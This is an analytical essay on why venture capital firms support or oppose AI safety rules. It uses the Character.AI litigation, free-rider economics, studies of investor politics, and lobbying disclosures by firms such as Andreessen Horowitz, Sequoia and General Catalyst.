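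Megan Garcia filed the lead lawsuit in October 2024, about two months after the deal, over the death of her 14-year-old son. He had died by suicide that February after long conversations with one of the chatbots, so the harm happened before the investors sold. Garcia and the families in four related cases agreed in January 2026 to a settlement that included Google, on confidential terms, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

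Kentucky's attorney general also sued over harm to minors. The complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, names the company and its two founders as defendants but none of its venture investors.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026, and its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to 404 Media reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits probably hastened the failure, but with losses this large the company might have failed without them.

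The venture investors had sold before Character.AI's bankruptcy, so the losses fell on other people. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid was about 1.3% of the valuation at which the venture investors had sold. Creditors, who may include families whose cases the company had not settled, will be paid before shareholders.

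It is not entirely clear who those shareholders were. TBPN Digest (2025) describes the company after the Google deal as employee-owned, with $100 million in cash, but the page on the settlements calls Google a part-owner. Employees didn't necessarily lose everything. Sun (2024) reported that their unvested options would continue to vest at $88 a share until July 2026, funded by the licensing deal. People who still held shares after that had no such protection.

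The case supports the view that a fund can escape the cost of its company's conduct, but it isn't evidence that the investors planned to. Axios attributed the deal to the founders being tired of raising money for an expensive business, not to fear of lawsuits. Google also had less reason than an ordinary buyer to lower its price to account for the risk of harm, because it mainly wanted the researchers and their technology. Google's later involvement in the settlements suggests that even this deal structure didn't fully protect the company.

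Once the fund had its cash from the sale, a strict new rule on companion chatbots could no longer reduce its profit on Character.AI. If the GP later opposed such a rule, the reason had to be its other holdings, its expectations about future investments or its beliefs.

### Funds without a deadline

If deadlines matter, firms that no longer face them should behave differently. Sequoia Capital, one of California's oldest venture firms, announced in 2021 that it would put its US and European business under an open-ended fund, which has no deadline for returning investors' money. This main fund holds shares in listed companies and finances smaller funds that back startups. The smaller funds still have end dates, but when a startup lists, Sequoia can move the shares into the main fund and keep them. Investors who want cash can ask to withdraw it.

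Sequoia should therefore mind delays less than a firm that has to sell soon. It should also care more about preventing accidents that happen after a listing, because it may still own the shares. Comparing Sequoia with other investors in the same AI companies could test both predictions, although one firm's behaviour can't prove them right or wrong.

A high required return makes distant harm seem small even to an investor who never has to sell. If Sequoia's partners required 25% a year, they would count a $1 billion loss ten years away as only $107 million today. At 10%, they would count it as $386 million.

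Other large firms have become less dependent on deadlines in practice. Huang notes that Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund, Thrive Capital and Sequoia have launched growth funds, which buy more shares in maturing companies so that the firm can support them for longer. Even Benchmark, which had kept its funds at around $500 million for nearly two decades, finished raising a growth fund of roughly $1.3 billion in June 2026. But growth funds buy at higher prices, and Huang points out that their results depend more on public markets and the timing of exits. A firm with such a fund may therefore hold a company for longer but become more sensitive to delay.

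### Why most investors let others pay

The date a firm plans to sell its stake may affect how much it dislikes a rule, but not whether it acts against the rule. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups with a common interest often fail to pursue it. If a campaign defeats a costly rule, every affected investor benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Each investor pays its full contribution but receives only part of the benefit, so it may prefer to let others pay, which Olson called free riding.

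Suppose that defeating a rule would be worth $1 billion to all venture investors together, and that a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of defeat by ten percentage points. The campaign has an expected value of $100 million to the group, so the group should pay for it. But a firm with 20% of the stakes would gain only $20 million from the campaign, for a net loss of $30 million if it paid alone. A firm would need more than 50% of the stakes to profit from paying alone.

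The result changes if the same campaign costs $3 million. A firm now needs only a little over 3% of the stakes to benefit from paying for everything. In general, a lone firm should pay if

share of the stakes × increase in the chance of defeat × value of defeat > cost of the campaign.

A few large firms can also solve the problem together. If three firms with 20% each split the $50 million campaign equally, each would pay $16.7 million for an expected gain of $20 million. If one dropped out, the other two would each have to pay $25 million, more than they expect to gain. Since the campaign needs all three, each has a reason to stay. A hundred firms with 1% each would find this much harder, because any one of them could leave without making much difference.

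These thresholds are too low if the GP pays for the campaign itself, because 80% of any increase in the fund's profit goes to the LPs. A GP with 20% of the stakes would receive only about $4 million in expected carry from the ten-point increase. To justify a $3 million campaign from carry alone, a GP would need 15% of the stakes. No GP could justify the $50 million campaign this way, because even one that held all the stakes would receive only $20 million in expected carry.

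Almost no venture firm has a share that large. US venture firms managed $1.38 trillion at the end of 2025, according to NVCA, but the median firm managed only $38 million. If firms' stakes in the rule were proportional to their assets, the median firm's share of the $100 million expected gain would be about $2,700. A firm would need about $41 billion under management for a 3% share and about $207 billion for a 15% share. But AI holdings are not spread in proportion to assets, so a smaller firm could have a large share of the stakes in a particular rule.

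Investors can also choose how much to spend, and each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. Suppose the increase in the chance of defeat is proportional to the square root of total spending, so that $50 million buys ten percentage points and $2 million buys two. If the firm with share *s* spends *x* million dollars, and for simplicity keeps all of its fund's gain, its expected benefit in millions is

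100*s* × √(*x*/50) − *x*.

This is highest when *x* equals 50*s*². If all the investors acted as one, they would spend $50 million. A firm with 20% of the stakes would spend $2 million on its own, and a firm with 10% would spend $500,000. But if the larger firm has already spent $2 million, the smaller one gains more by spending nothing. The largest stakeholder therefore pays for the whole campaign, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

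Venture firms can also free-ride on AI developers, which often have more at stake and employ their own lobbyists. If the developers are already campaigning, an investor's contribution may barely change the chance of defeat. In that case, the calculation above overstates what even a large firm should spend.

A firm may still campaign if it receives something that free riders don't, which Olson called a selective incentive. A GP that helps write a bill may win an exemption for its own companies, and one that becomes known for defending startups may attract founders. In an interview for PitchBook-NVCA, Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures argues that anyone who launches a venture firm now needs a public personal brand, and says that some big funds already have "real content engines". Public opposition to regulation could serve partly as advertising, which would help explain campaigns that seem too expensive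 given the firm's share of the stakes.

### Why the largest holding may matter more than concentration

Olson's argument is about a firm's share of the total stakes. That share can be tiny even when the firm's holdings are highly concentrated, as in a $30 million fund with half its value in one AI startup.

Holding concentration and sector exposure can also lead to opposite predictions. Suppose a rule makes frontier developers worth 10% less but startups that build on their models worth 2% more, perhaps because customers trust the models more. One firm has 60% of its money in a frontier developer and the rest in biotech. A second has all its money in sixty startups that build on AI models. A third has 60% in a defence contractor that the rule doesn't affect and 40% in such startups.

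The biotech investor's portfolio loses 6%. The firm with sixty startups gains 2%, although it has the highest sector exposure. The defence investor gains 0.8%, although its holdings are as concentrated as the biotech investor's. Sector exposure or concentration alone would not have been enough to identify the biotech investor as the one firm with a financial reason to oppose the rule.

A liability law that covered every company using AI could reverse the result, and the firm with sixty startups might lose the most.

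Even investors whose money is all in frontier developers may disagree about a safety rule. Suppose one developer already tests its models thoroughly, and a new testing rule would force a careless rival to do the same. The rule might raise the first developer's value by 3% and reduce the rival's by 5%. An investor with $10 billion in the careful developer would gain $300 million, while one with $10 billion in the rival would lose $500 million. An investor with $10 billion in each would lose $200 million overall, but taking either side would offend one of its companies.

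A company's own politics could influence its investors in other ways. GPs hear about bills from the founders they back, and depend on those founders for information and the chance to buy more shares. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law. A GP whose largest holding was Anthropic would have risked an important relationship by attacking the bill, even if the GP thought the bill would harm the rest of the portfolio.

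These relationships are unusually important because the leading developers are so large. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's last private round, a 0.1% stake was worth $965 million, more than three times what the average US venture firm manages in total. For a firm with such a stake, which developer it owns could matter more than everything else in its portfolio.

A match between investors' positions and those of their companies wouldn't prove that the holdings caused the positions. An investor who worries about AI risk may buy into Anthropic because the company emphasises safety, and an investor who dislikes regulation may prefer a developer that fights it. Comparing an investor's position before and after a purchase or sale would give more convincing evidence. If the position changes when the portfolio does, financial interest is a likely cause, and if it doesn't, the investor's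 beliefs probably matter more.

### Six predictions that could fail

At least three things other than portfolio features could explain investors' lobbying. Investors may act on ideology, large firms may simply have more money to spend on politics, or investors may take the position of whichever frontier developer they own a stake in. The third explanation also concerns the portfolio, but it depends on which company the fund holds rather than how the fund is structured. Several explanations can be true at once, so the useful predictions are those that differ between explanations when other features are held constant.

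| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law returns | Investors fight approval before release much harder than disclosure rules | They fight both equally hard |
| Fixed fund life | Among investors in the same company, those who must sell or raise a fund soon oppose delay most, and they lose interest after selling | Firms without deadlines oppose delay just as strongly, or opposition continues unchanged after a sale |
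| Concentrated holdings | Among firms of similar size, those with the most money in the companies a rule covers spend most to fight it | Spending is unrelated to those holdings |
| Ideology | Partners' earlier political views predict their positions even when their firms own similar companies | Partners with opposite views take the same position when they own the same companies, or change position when their holdings change |
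| Firm size | The largest firms spend most, whatever they own | Large firms with little at stake stay out, while smaller firms with more at stake spend heavily |
| Which frontier developer the firm owns | Investors in rival developers split over a bill when the developers do | They take the same position despite the developers' disagreement |

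## Statistical studies of investors and political activity

Economists and political scientists have studied investors' politics using far more data than the fight over AI rules has produced. Most of their studies cover campaign donations, lobbying budgets or attitudes to regulation in general. They can still help distinguish between explanations for investors' positions, especially ideology and financial interest, because they show whether investors' politics influence their financial decisions or the reverse.

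### What happens when an investor buys into a company

The largest study, *Investing in influence* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2025), concerns institutional investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which own shares in many listed companies. It examines 67,541 cases between 1980 and 2018 in which such an investor bought at least 1% of a company within a quarter. Many large companies run a political action committee (PAC), a fund that gives limited sums to candidates in the company's name. The researchers tested whether a company's PAC began to support the same members of the House of Representatives as the investor's PAC.

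After the purchase, the company's PAC became more likely to fund a politician whom the investor supported. The existing link between their giving, a little over 4 percentage points, grew by 1.3 points, which is a 31% increase but small in absolute terms. The estimate accounts for each company's and each investor's usual preference for certain districts, and for changes in how much each gives overall.

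Bertrand and colleagues tested whether investors were simply buying into companies whose politics were already moving toward their own. They looked at companies that joined a stock index such as the S&P 500, because funds that track the index have to buy the shares whatever the company's politics. In the strictest version of this test, the increase was 1.32 points, almost the same as the 1.34 points in the full sample. Companies and investors had not been converging before the purchase, and the link weakened after an investor sold its whole stake. Around the time of the purchase, the companies' pattern of giving also changed more than the investors' did, which suggests that the companies were adapting to the investors.

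The managers of these companies may be courting shareholder votes. The increase was nearly four times as large in election cycles when the company faced at least one shareholder proposal as in other cycles. It was also larger when the investor gained a board seat, which happened in about 5% of the purchases.

Bertrand and colleagues think the investors' own politics are a more likely motive for steering donations than helping the company's business. As institutions came to own more of a company, its PAC gave less to members of the committees that handle the issues the company lobbies on. Investors that gave mainly to one party had about twice the effect of those that divided their money more evenly. Privately owned investors, which face less outside scrutiny, had more than twice the effect of publicly owned ones. Company donations also shifted toward the politicians whom the investor's employees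 supported with their own money, even after the researchers controlled for the investor's PAC donations.

The committee result may also be explained by asset managers wanting allies on the committees that oversee finance, who are of little use to a software company in the portfolio. The motive would still be profit, but the investor's own rather than the portfolio company's. The results on partisanship and employees' donations are harder to explain this way, although the authors accept that personal donations can be strategic too.

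Venture capital firms could have more or less influence over their companies than these investors do. A general partner often owns much more than 1% of a startup and may sit on its board, which could give it more influence. But founders now control many startup boards, and few startups hold contested shareholder votes. The study also measures investors' effect on companies, whereas the portfolio explanation of AI politics depends on the reverse effect. An index fund with thousands of holdings has little reason to adopt the politics of any one of them, but a venture firm with a large part of its value in one frontier developer has much more reason to adopt that developer's politics.

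### Whether venture-backed companies lobby more

*The effect of venture capital backing on companies’ subsequent lobbying efforts* (Alakent, Ozer and Goktan, 2019) studied companies that went public between 1999 and 2014. Companies with venture backing spent less on lobbying than those without it, but venture-backed companies that invested heavily in research and development spent more. The abstract doesn't give the size of these differences.

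AI developers are extremely research-intensive, so the second result is the closer parallel. It might mean that companies with valuable new technology have more to gain from shaping the law. The lower spending of the other venture-backed companies is harder to interpret, because their investors may have discouraged lobbying or may have picked businesses that had less to do with the government. The study counts what companies spent after going public, when many venture investors are preparing to sell. It doesn't measure whether general partners pay for lobbying themselves.

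A general partner would have a clear financial reason to encourage political activity if it led to better exits. In *Essays on Political Economy and Venture Capital* (2026), Wanji Wu of the University of Leeds found some evidence that it does. Venture-backed companies whose chief executives donated to politicians were more likely to be sold or go public, did so sooner, and were less likely to be liquidated. The pattern was stronger in election years and in states with more corruption, and it did not depend on which party received the money.

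Government contracts may be part of the reason. Wu found signs that donations influenced who won them, and *Government Contracting and Venture Capital Exit Outcomes* (Suleymanov, Cumming and Javakhadze, 2025) found that startups with federal contracts had better exits. *The Consequences of Political Donations for IPO Premium and Performance* (Gounopoulos, Mazouz and Wood) linked directors' donations to higher valuations at listing, but mostly among companies without venture backing. Among venture-backed companies with strong corporate governance, the donations were more closely linked to survival after listing.

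Chief executives who can afford to donate may already run stronger companies, so it is hard to know how much the donations achieved. If a company donates to win contracts, its investors could be more cautious about attacking a safety rule that officials support, because the company wants those officials to like it.

### How politics shapes the portfolio

If investors choose companies partly for political reasons, a match between a GP's holdings and its position on a bill may be weak evidence of financial interest. Wu, Symitsi and Bozos (2024), in *Partisan Bias in Venture Capital Financing*, tested whether shared politics makes a deal more likely. They used donation records to score how similar a venture firm's partners were politically to a startup's chief executive. Their data covered 37,717 US deals from 2000 to 2021, with 2,516 venture firms and 9,138 companies. They compared the startup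 in each deal with others in the same year, industry, stage and state that the firm had not funded.

Greater political similarity between an investor and a startup raised the probability of a deal by about 13%. Wu and colleagues tested whether politics was the cause by using the expansion of Sinclair Broadcast Group, a television company whose arrival in a local market tends to move residents' views to the right. Pairs of investors and startups affected by Sinclair's arrival became more alike politically and were 29.3% more likely to do a deal than unaffected pairs.

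The politically similar pairs then did worse. A one-unit increase in the similarity score lowered the probability of a successful exit by 5% and slowed exits by about 19.8%. Successful exits also became less likely when a change of partners brought a venture firm closer to a chief executive's politics. Wu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence and groupthink are the cause. Alignment with the president's party offset the disadvantage for similar pairs, perhaps because it helped the companies obtain government resources.

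Paaso (2025), in *Discussion of Homroy and Mkrtchyan (2025)*, compared four studies of shared politics in venture capital, including the one from Leeds. All four found that shared politics makes a deal more likely, but two found worse results afterward and two found better ones. Paaso considered some of the favourable estimates implausibly large, such as a doubling of the chance of a stock market listing.

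Other kinds of data support the finding about deals. Zhang (2025), in *Political Distance and Venture Capital Match Formation*, used presidential votes to measure the political gap between investors' and startups' home counties. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap reduced the rate of investment by roughly 8%. Wintoki and Xi (2020), in *Partisan Bias in Fund Portfolios*, found that fund managers put more money into companies whose executives and directors shared their party, without earning better returns.

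As a rough calculation, suppose half of all AI founders favour a safety rule and half oppose it, and a venture firm is 13% more likely to back founders who share its view. About 53% of the firm's companies would then agree with it. A preference of this size would create only a faint link between a firm's holdings and its politics, so a strong link in a study of AI rules would need another explanation. But the preference may be much stronger when investors choose between frontier developers, whose attitudes to regulation are well known, than when they choose between ordinary startups whose founders happen to vote differently.

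Paaso adds that people who share a party may invest together because they have similar views of the world, not because they like each other. A partner who expects AI to transform defence might back defence startups and oppose limits on military AI for the same reason. The partner's holdings and policy position would then match even if neither had caused the other.

### Distrust of regulation before the money arrives

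The best evidence that views about regulation can precede financial interests concerns founders rather than investors. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They received 691 responses, a 16% response rate, and compared the American respondents with political donors and the general public.

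Three-quarters of these entrepreneurs had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 83% favoured higher taxes on people earning more than $1 million a year. Yet their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. Asked to choose among four combinations of policies, 60.1% wanted the government to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes but not to regulate business tightly, compared with 34.7% of Democratic donors.

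Self-interest could explain this result, because regulation might reduce the value of the entrepreneurs' companies. Broockman and colleagues therefore asked about industries in which most of the entrepreneurs had no stake. Half the respondents judged whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the others judged whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the technology entrepreneurs, 93% called Uber's practice fair and 96% said the same of the florists'. Most members of the public, in both parties, thought the florists were unfair.

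The entrepreneurs were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. The gap was about as wide for those industries as for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. If the entrepreneurs had only been protecting their own industry, the gap should have been much wider for technology.

The entrepreneurs' distrust of regulation varied by industry, however. Broockman and colleagues randomly varied the wording of a statement that government regulation does more harm than good. On a four-point scale, the entrepreneurs' agreement rose by 0.28 points when the statement named the technology industry, but fell by 0.50 points for finance and 0.37 points for pharmaceuticals. People who dislike regulation in general may therefore accept more of it where they can see the danger. An investor's reaction to an AI safety rule could depend on whether the investor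 sees AI as more like software or more like a drug.

The researchers also surveyed students at Stanford University, which produces more founders of funded technology companies than any other US university. Among computer science majors, 57% chose the same combination of redistribution and light regulation, compared with 39% of biology majors. Few of the students could have had a large financial stake in technology yet. Some may have been thinking about their future careers, but that wouldn't easily explain why they defended florists or supported higher taxes on the wealthy.

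Broockman and colleagues caution that their survey can't prove what caused these views, and they don't claim that financial interests are unimportant. Their respondents answered questions about taxis and employment law, years before AI safety bills became a major issue. If GPs think like founders, many would start out suspicious of an AI safety bill whatever their funds own. That would help explain why venture investors as a group resist regulation, but not why they disagree with each other. About a fifth of the entrepreneurs, however, chose one of the two combinations with tight regulation, so a study of investors would probably find enough variation to test whether earlier beliefs predict their positions.

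### What businesses told the European Union

Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it asked companies and other organisations what the law should require. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the responses that EU-based organisations submitted between February and June 2020. Of these, 201 came from companies and business associations. Respondents rated the importance of mandatory requirements in six areas, including training data, record-keeping, human oversight and liability. The researchers averaged each respondent's ratings into a score from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant the respondent wanted stricter rules.

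Businesses scored 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. They wanted weaker rules than the other groups but still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies and associations scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. This is mild evidence against the idea that being in the AI business is enough to make a company oppose AI rules, although only 52 respondents were in technology.

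National differences fit the financial explanation somewhat better. The predicted score for a business fell from about 4.4 in the countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest. But this comparison is based on the strength of the AI sector in a company's home country, not on how much the company had at stake.

Supporting rules in principle carries little risk before anyone has drafted them. In June 2023, after the European Parliament had adopted its version of the act, about 150 executives signed an open letter calling for laxer regulation. Investors may likewise support "sensible regulation" but oppose a particular bill. The study can't show whether they do, because it has no separate category for investors. Its six areas also leave out rules requiring approval before release, which investors should fear most because their returns follow a power law.

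### What a direct test would need

No known study relates investors' positions on AI safety rules to the features of their funds. Researchers could build much of the data for one from existing sources. Suleymanov and colleagues matched 69,371 investments by 3,375 venture firms to federal contract records, and Wu and colleagues matched deals to campaign donations. The same methods could link investors to open letters, public statements and lobbying records on AI.

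Investors' holdings would be the hardest variable to measure. Deal databases record when a firm invested and estimate how much, but a $20 million stake from 2021 may now be worth $1 billion or nothing, or the firm may have sold it. A researcher would need estimates of current stakes, the end dates of the funds that own them, and when each firm next planned to raise money.

The basic dataset would have one row for each firm and each bill. It would record whether the firm supported the bill, opposed it or took no known position, and separately what it spent, so that silent firms don't count as neutral. Among firms with known positions, the main regression could be

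opposition = average for the bill + *a* × exposure + *b* × deadline + *c* × earlier politics + *d* × firm size + *e* × developer owned + error.

Exposure is the share of the firm's capital in companies the bill covers. Deadline measures how soon the firm has to sell or raise another fund. Earlier politics comes from partners' donations or statements before they bought their AI holdings, and "developer owned" is a set of indicators, one for each frontier developer. Many partners make no donations, and Paaso warns that a study can go wrong by treating non-donors as politically neutral.

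This equation has no separate term for power-law returns because nearly all venture firms share them. Their effect would show up in the average opposition to each bill, which should be much higher for bills that require approval before release than for bills that require disclosure. To test who pays for campaigns, the researcher would replace opposition with spending, and exposure with the firm's share of the stakes.

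There may be too few independent firms for the regression to give clear answers. Suppose 65% of highly exposed firms oppose a bill, compared with 35% of the rest. A researcher would need about 40 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level. Detecting a gap of 60% to 40% would require about 95 in each. Thousands of venture firms exist, but few own a substantial part of a frontier developer, and many of those invest together.

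Firms that invest together may copy each other's political positions. If 80 firms fall into ten groups of eight, and positions within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the 80 firms provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. Adding bills helps show how the same firm reacts to different rules, but it adds little to comparisons between firms. If a firm's positions on different bills have a correlation of 0.8, observing it on 20 bills provides little more information for those comparisons than observing it on one.

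The effect of investing in a particular developer would be the hardest to isolate. Investors in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI form only three groups, however many firms are in each, so anything else the firms in one group have in common could be mistaken for an effect of their stake in that developer.

A confidential survey would avoid some of these problems. If GPs responded at the same rate as the technology entrepreneurs, surveying one GP at each of the 2,516 firms in the Leeds data would produce about 400 responses. Each GP could rate several hypothetical bills that randomly varied the type of rule, the length of any delay and the size of company covered. The ratings would show whether GPs object more to approval requirements than to disclosure requirements, and whether those with an approaching deadline object more to delay. They would also include the views of investors who stay silent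 in public. However, GPs can rate a bill without spending money, so the survey wouldn't show who would pay for a campaign, and the largest firms might not reply.

To show that investors' holdings cause their policy positions, a researcher would need investors whose holdings changed for reasons unrelated to their views on AI, as happens when an index fund has to buy a stock. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in 2026 nearly meets this condition, because it gave SpaceX's existing investors a stake in a frontier developer that many of them had not chosen. The researcher could compare the SpaceX investors' positions on AI bills before and after the deal with those of similar investors, leaving out anyone who already owned xAI. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who invested in one of Elon Musk's companies may already have shared some of his politics.

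Researchers could use Anthropic's stock market listing to test whether investors stop opposing AI safety rules once they sell their shares. Anthropic's early investors will become free to sell on dates fixed in advance. Researchers could compare these investors' positions on rules that cover both Anthropic and OpenAI with the positions of OpenAI's investors, who still own shares in a private company.

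Researchers could also compare partners at the same firm, who share a portfolio. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, while John O'Farrell, one of the firm's general partners, backed Kamala Harris, according to Fortune (2024). That disagreement was about an election, not an AI rule. If partners at many firms split over AI bills in line with their earlier politics, ideology would explain differences that their shared holdings can't.

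There are so few firms and so many ways to measure exposure that a researcher who tried enough combinations would probably find one that seemed to predict investors' positions. Broockman and colleagues guarded against this by registering their main predictions before collecting the data. A study of AI investors would need to do the same, and also decide in advance how to classify a firm that praises safety rules in general but opposes every bill.

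## Lobbying disclosures compared with portfolios

Federal lobbying reports show how much investors spend on lobbying, so comparing them with portfolios gives a rough test of the financial explanation. The explanation fares poorly, because investors in the same frontier developers have spent very different sums on lobbying, and firm size accounts for only part of the difference. The comparison is limited, though, because lobbying totals and assets are both known for only three large venture firms.

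### What venture firms report spending

Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2024, according to The American Bazaar, a news site summarising TechCrunch's reporting. By August 2025 the firm had reported another $1.49 million for that year, compared with $1.40 million for the National Venture Capital Association, $500,000 for General Catalyst and $120,000 for Sequoia. Founders Fund reported little or no lobbying. The 2025 figures should cover the first half of the year, since second-quarter reports are due in July.

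The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government, puts Andreessen Horowitz's total lobbying spending for 2023 to 2025 at $6.24 million. Subtracting the firm's 2023 and 2024 spending leaves about $3.5 million for 2025, more than three times the 2023 figure. The firm appears to have spent about $2 million of that in the second half of 2025, when the Trump administration was preparing its executive order against state AI laws. These figures are rough because the two sources may count slightly differently. In the first quarter of 2026 the firm reported $660,000, below its 2025 average of about $870,000 a quarter.

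DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on lobbying in 2025 and places Andreessen Horowitz among the ten technology companies that spent the most. Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a small part of OpenAI, therefore seems to have spent more than OpenAI did. Much of the firm's lobbying was about subjects other than its AI holdings, which may help explain the difference.

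The order of lobbying spending changed in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Andreessen Horowitz may have spent less in the first quarter because it was free riding on the developers' lobbying, but lobbying budgets change for many reasons. Money spent on AI lobbying also isn't always spent against safety rules. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53.

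### How much of the lobbying concerns AI

Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying began with finance. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* lists two registrations for the firm. One covers only securities, commodities and crypto laws. The other, which appears to be later, adds three health laws and "Artificial Intelligence legislation", the last of eleven items. The firm's later reports show contacts with Congress, the White House, the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Health and Human Services.

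The firm next added defence to its lobbying disclosures. The annual defence policy bill first appeared in its report for the third quarter of 2023, and the National Security Council in its report for the second quarter of 2024, according to TechCrunch's *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. Congress.wiki's short summary of the firm's filings covers crypto, money-laundering rules and tax, but not AI. The summary is clearly incomplete, but it shows how much of the record is about finance.

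The Revolving Door Project lists $385,000 in fees from Andreessen Horowitz to outside lobbying firms for the first quarter of 2026. Of this, $280,000 went to three firms that lobbied on both AI and digital assets, $80,000 to one that covered technology, crypto and energy, and $25,000 to one that worked on government purchasing. No firm with a known fee worked on AI alone, so AI could account for anywhere from almost none to more than 90% of these fees. Its share probably isn't negligible, because one of the three firms, Mehlman Consulting, earned more from AI-related lobbying that quarter than any other lobbying firm. Andreessen Horowitz's own total of $660,000 should already include these fees, so adding them to it would count them twice.

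NVCA spends most of its lobbying effort on issues other than AI. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025 mentions AI in one of 13 issue areas. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 mentions AI in two of 12, science and health. The first bill listed in the later report is the Carried Interest Fairness Act, which would raise taxes on fund managers' share of investment profits. The report also names bills on crypto, energy permits, small-company fundraising and defence.

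The only AI bill in either report is the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to shared computing power and data. Neither report lists a safety bill or a bill to override state AI laws, although NVCA publicly supports a single federal standard. Its lobbyists may have discussed preemption under the heading "Artificial Intelligence policy issues", which is broad enough to cover almost any AI issue. But the emphasis on tax and fundraising makes sense for a trade association. Higher taxes on carried interest would hurt every general partner, whereas an AI rule may hurt some of NVCA's members and help others.

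NVCA spent $648,117 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to the lobbying data service Legis1. If it spent about the same in the fourth quarter and divided the money equally among the 12 areas, about $108,000 went to the two that mention AI. The true figure could be much lower, because both areas include other subjects, or much higher if AI took up most of the lobbyists' time.

Some reports give even less detail. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) filed in July describes the lobbying as an effort to "Educate Members on artificial intelligence, defense innovation, emerging technologies, and the venture capital sector" and names no bill on any of these subjects. That description could fit a campaign to defeat a licensing law or a series of introductory briefings.

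Even a lobbying report that is plainly about AI may have nothing to do with safety. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues, which include chip exports and permits for data centres. Researchers also can't easily sort the reports by category, because, as the blogger cainhillier notes in *Feeling the Elephant*, AI lobbying could belong under software, electronics, telecommunications or venture capital.

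### Eight venture firms side by side

The table compares eight prominent firms. The asset figure for Andreessen Horowitz comes from *Andreessen Horowitz* in the investor database FINTRX, Sequoia's from a copy of the Wikipedia article *Sequoia Capital*, and General Catalyst's from NeuronFeed's *General Catalyst*, the weakest of the three sources. The column on frontier developers lists publicly known investments and may be incomplete, and entries marked "unknown" are not necessarily zero.

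| Firm | Assets | AI exposure | Frontier developers held | Fund type | Federal lobbying, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | $106 billion | About 40% of new capital in 2026 | OpenAI, xAI | Separate venture and growth funds | $1.49 million |
| Sequoia | About $56 billion | Unknown | OpenAI, Anthropic | Open-ended main fund that finances smaller fixed-term funds | $120,000 |
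| General Catalyst | Over $43 billion | Unknown | Anthropic | Venture and growth funds | $500,000 |
| Founders Fund | Unknown | Unknown | xAI, through SpaceX | Venture and growth funds | Little or none |
| Khosla Ventures | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Menlo Ventures | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lightspeed | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
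| Y Combinator | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Small stakes in many young startups | Unknown |

Lobbying is a tiny expense for all three firms with known assets. For every $1 million it managed, Andreessen Horowitz spent about $14 on federal lobbying in those six months, General Catalyst about $12 and Sequoia about $2. Sequoia is the outlier on these figures. At General Catalyst's rate, Andreessen Horowitz would have spent about $1.2 million, not far below its actual total, and Sequoia would have spent about $650,000, more than five times what it reported.

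But the result depends heavily on how Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) counts its assets. In a 2025 job advertisement, the firm said it managed $45 billion. At that size, it spent about $33 on lobbying per $1 million in assets, nearly three times General Catalyst's rate. The firm has raised more money since then, and the $106 billion figure probably includes money that limited partners have promised but not yet paid, so the best figure for mid-2025 is probably between the two. Sequoia's rate is the lowest with either figure.

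Andreessen Horowitz manages $106 billion, almost 8% of US venture assets. By the earlier free-rider calculation, a share that large could justify a $3 million campaign if the firm's funds paid for it, but not if the partners paid for it out of their carry.

The cost of lobbying can't explain why other large firms do so little of it. A firm that charges a 2% fee on $10 billion takes in $200 million a year, and Andreessen Horowitz's entire federal lobbying bill for 2025 would be less than 2% of that. At the same rate, a firm managing $38 million, the industry median, takes in about $760,000 a year and couldn't pay for one full-time lobbyist without cutting its investment staff. Size therefore helps show which firms can afford to lobby, but it is a poor guide to which of those firms do.

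### Firms with similar stakes

Sequoia and General Catalyst are the most similar pair in the table. Both manage around $50 billion and own shares in Anthropic, which General Catalyst lists among its portfolio companies, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest General Catalyst News & Updates*. General Catalyst is probably the smaller of the two, but it spent about four times as much on lobbying. The sizes of their stakes in Anthropic are unknown, so General Catalyst may have had a larger investment to protect.

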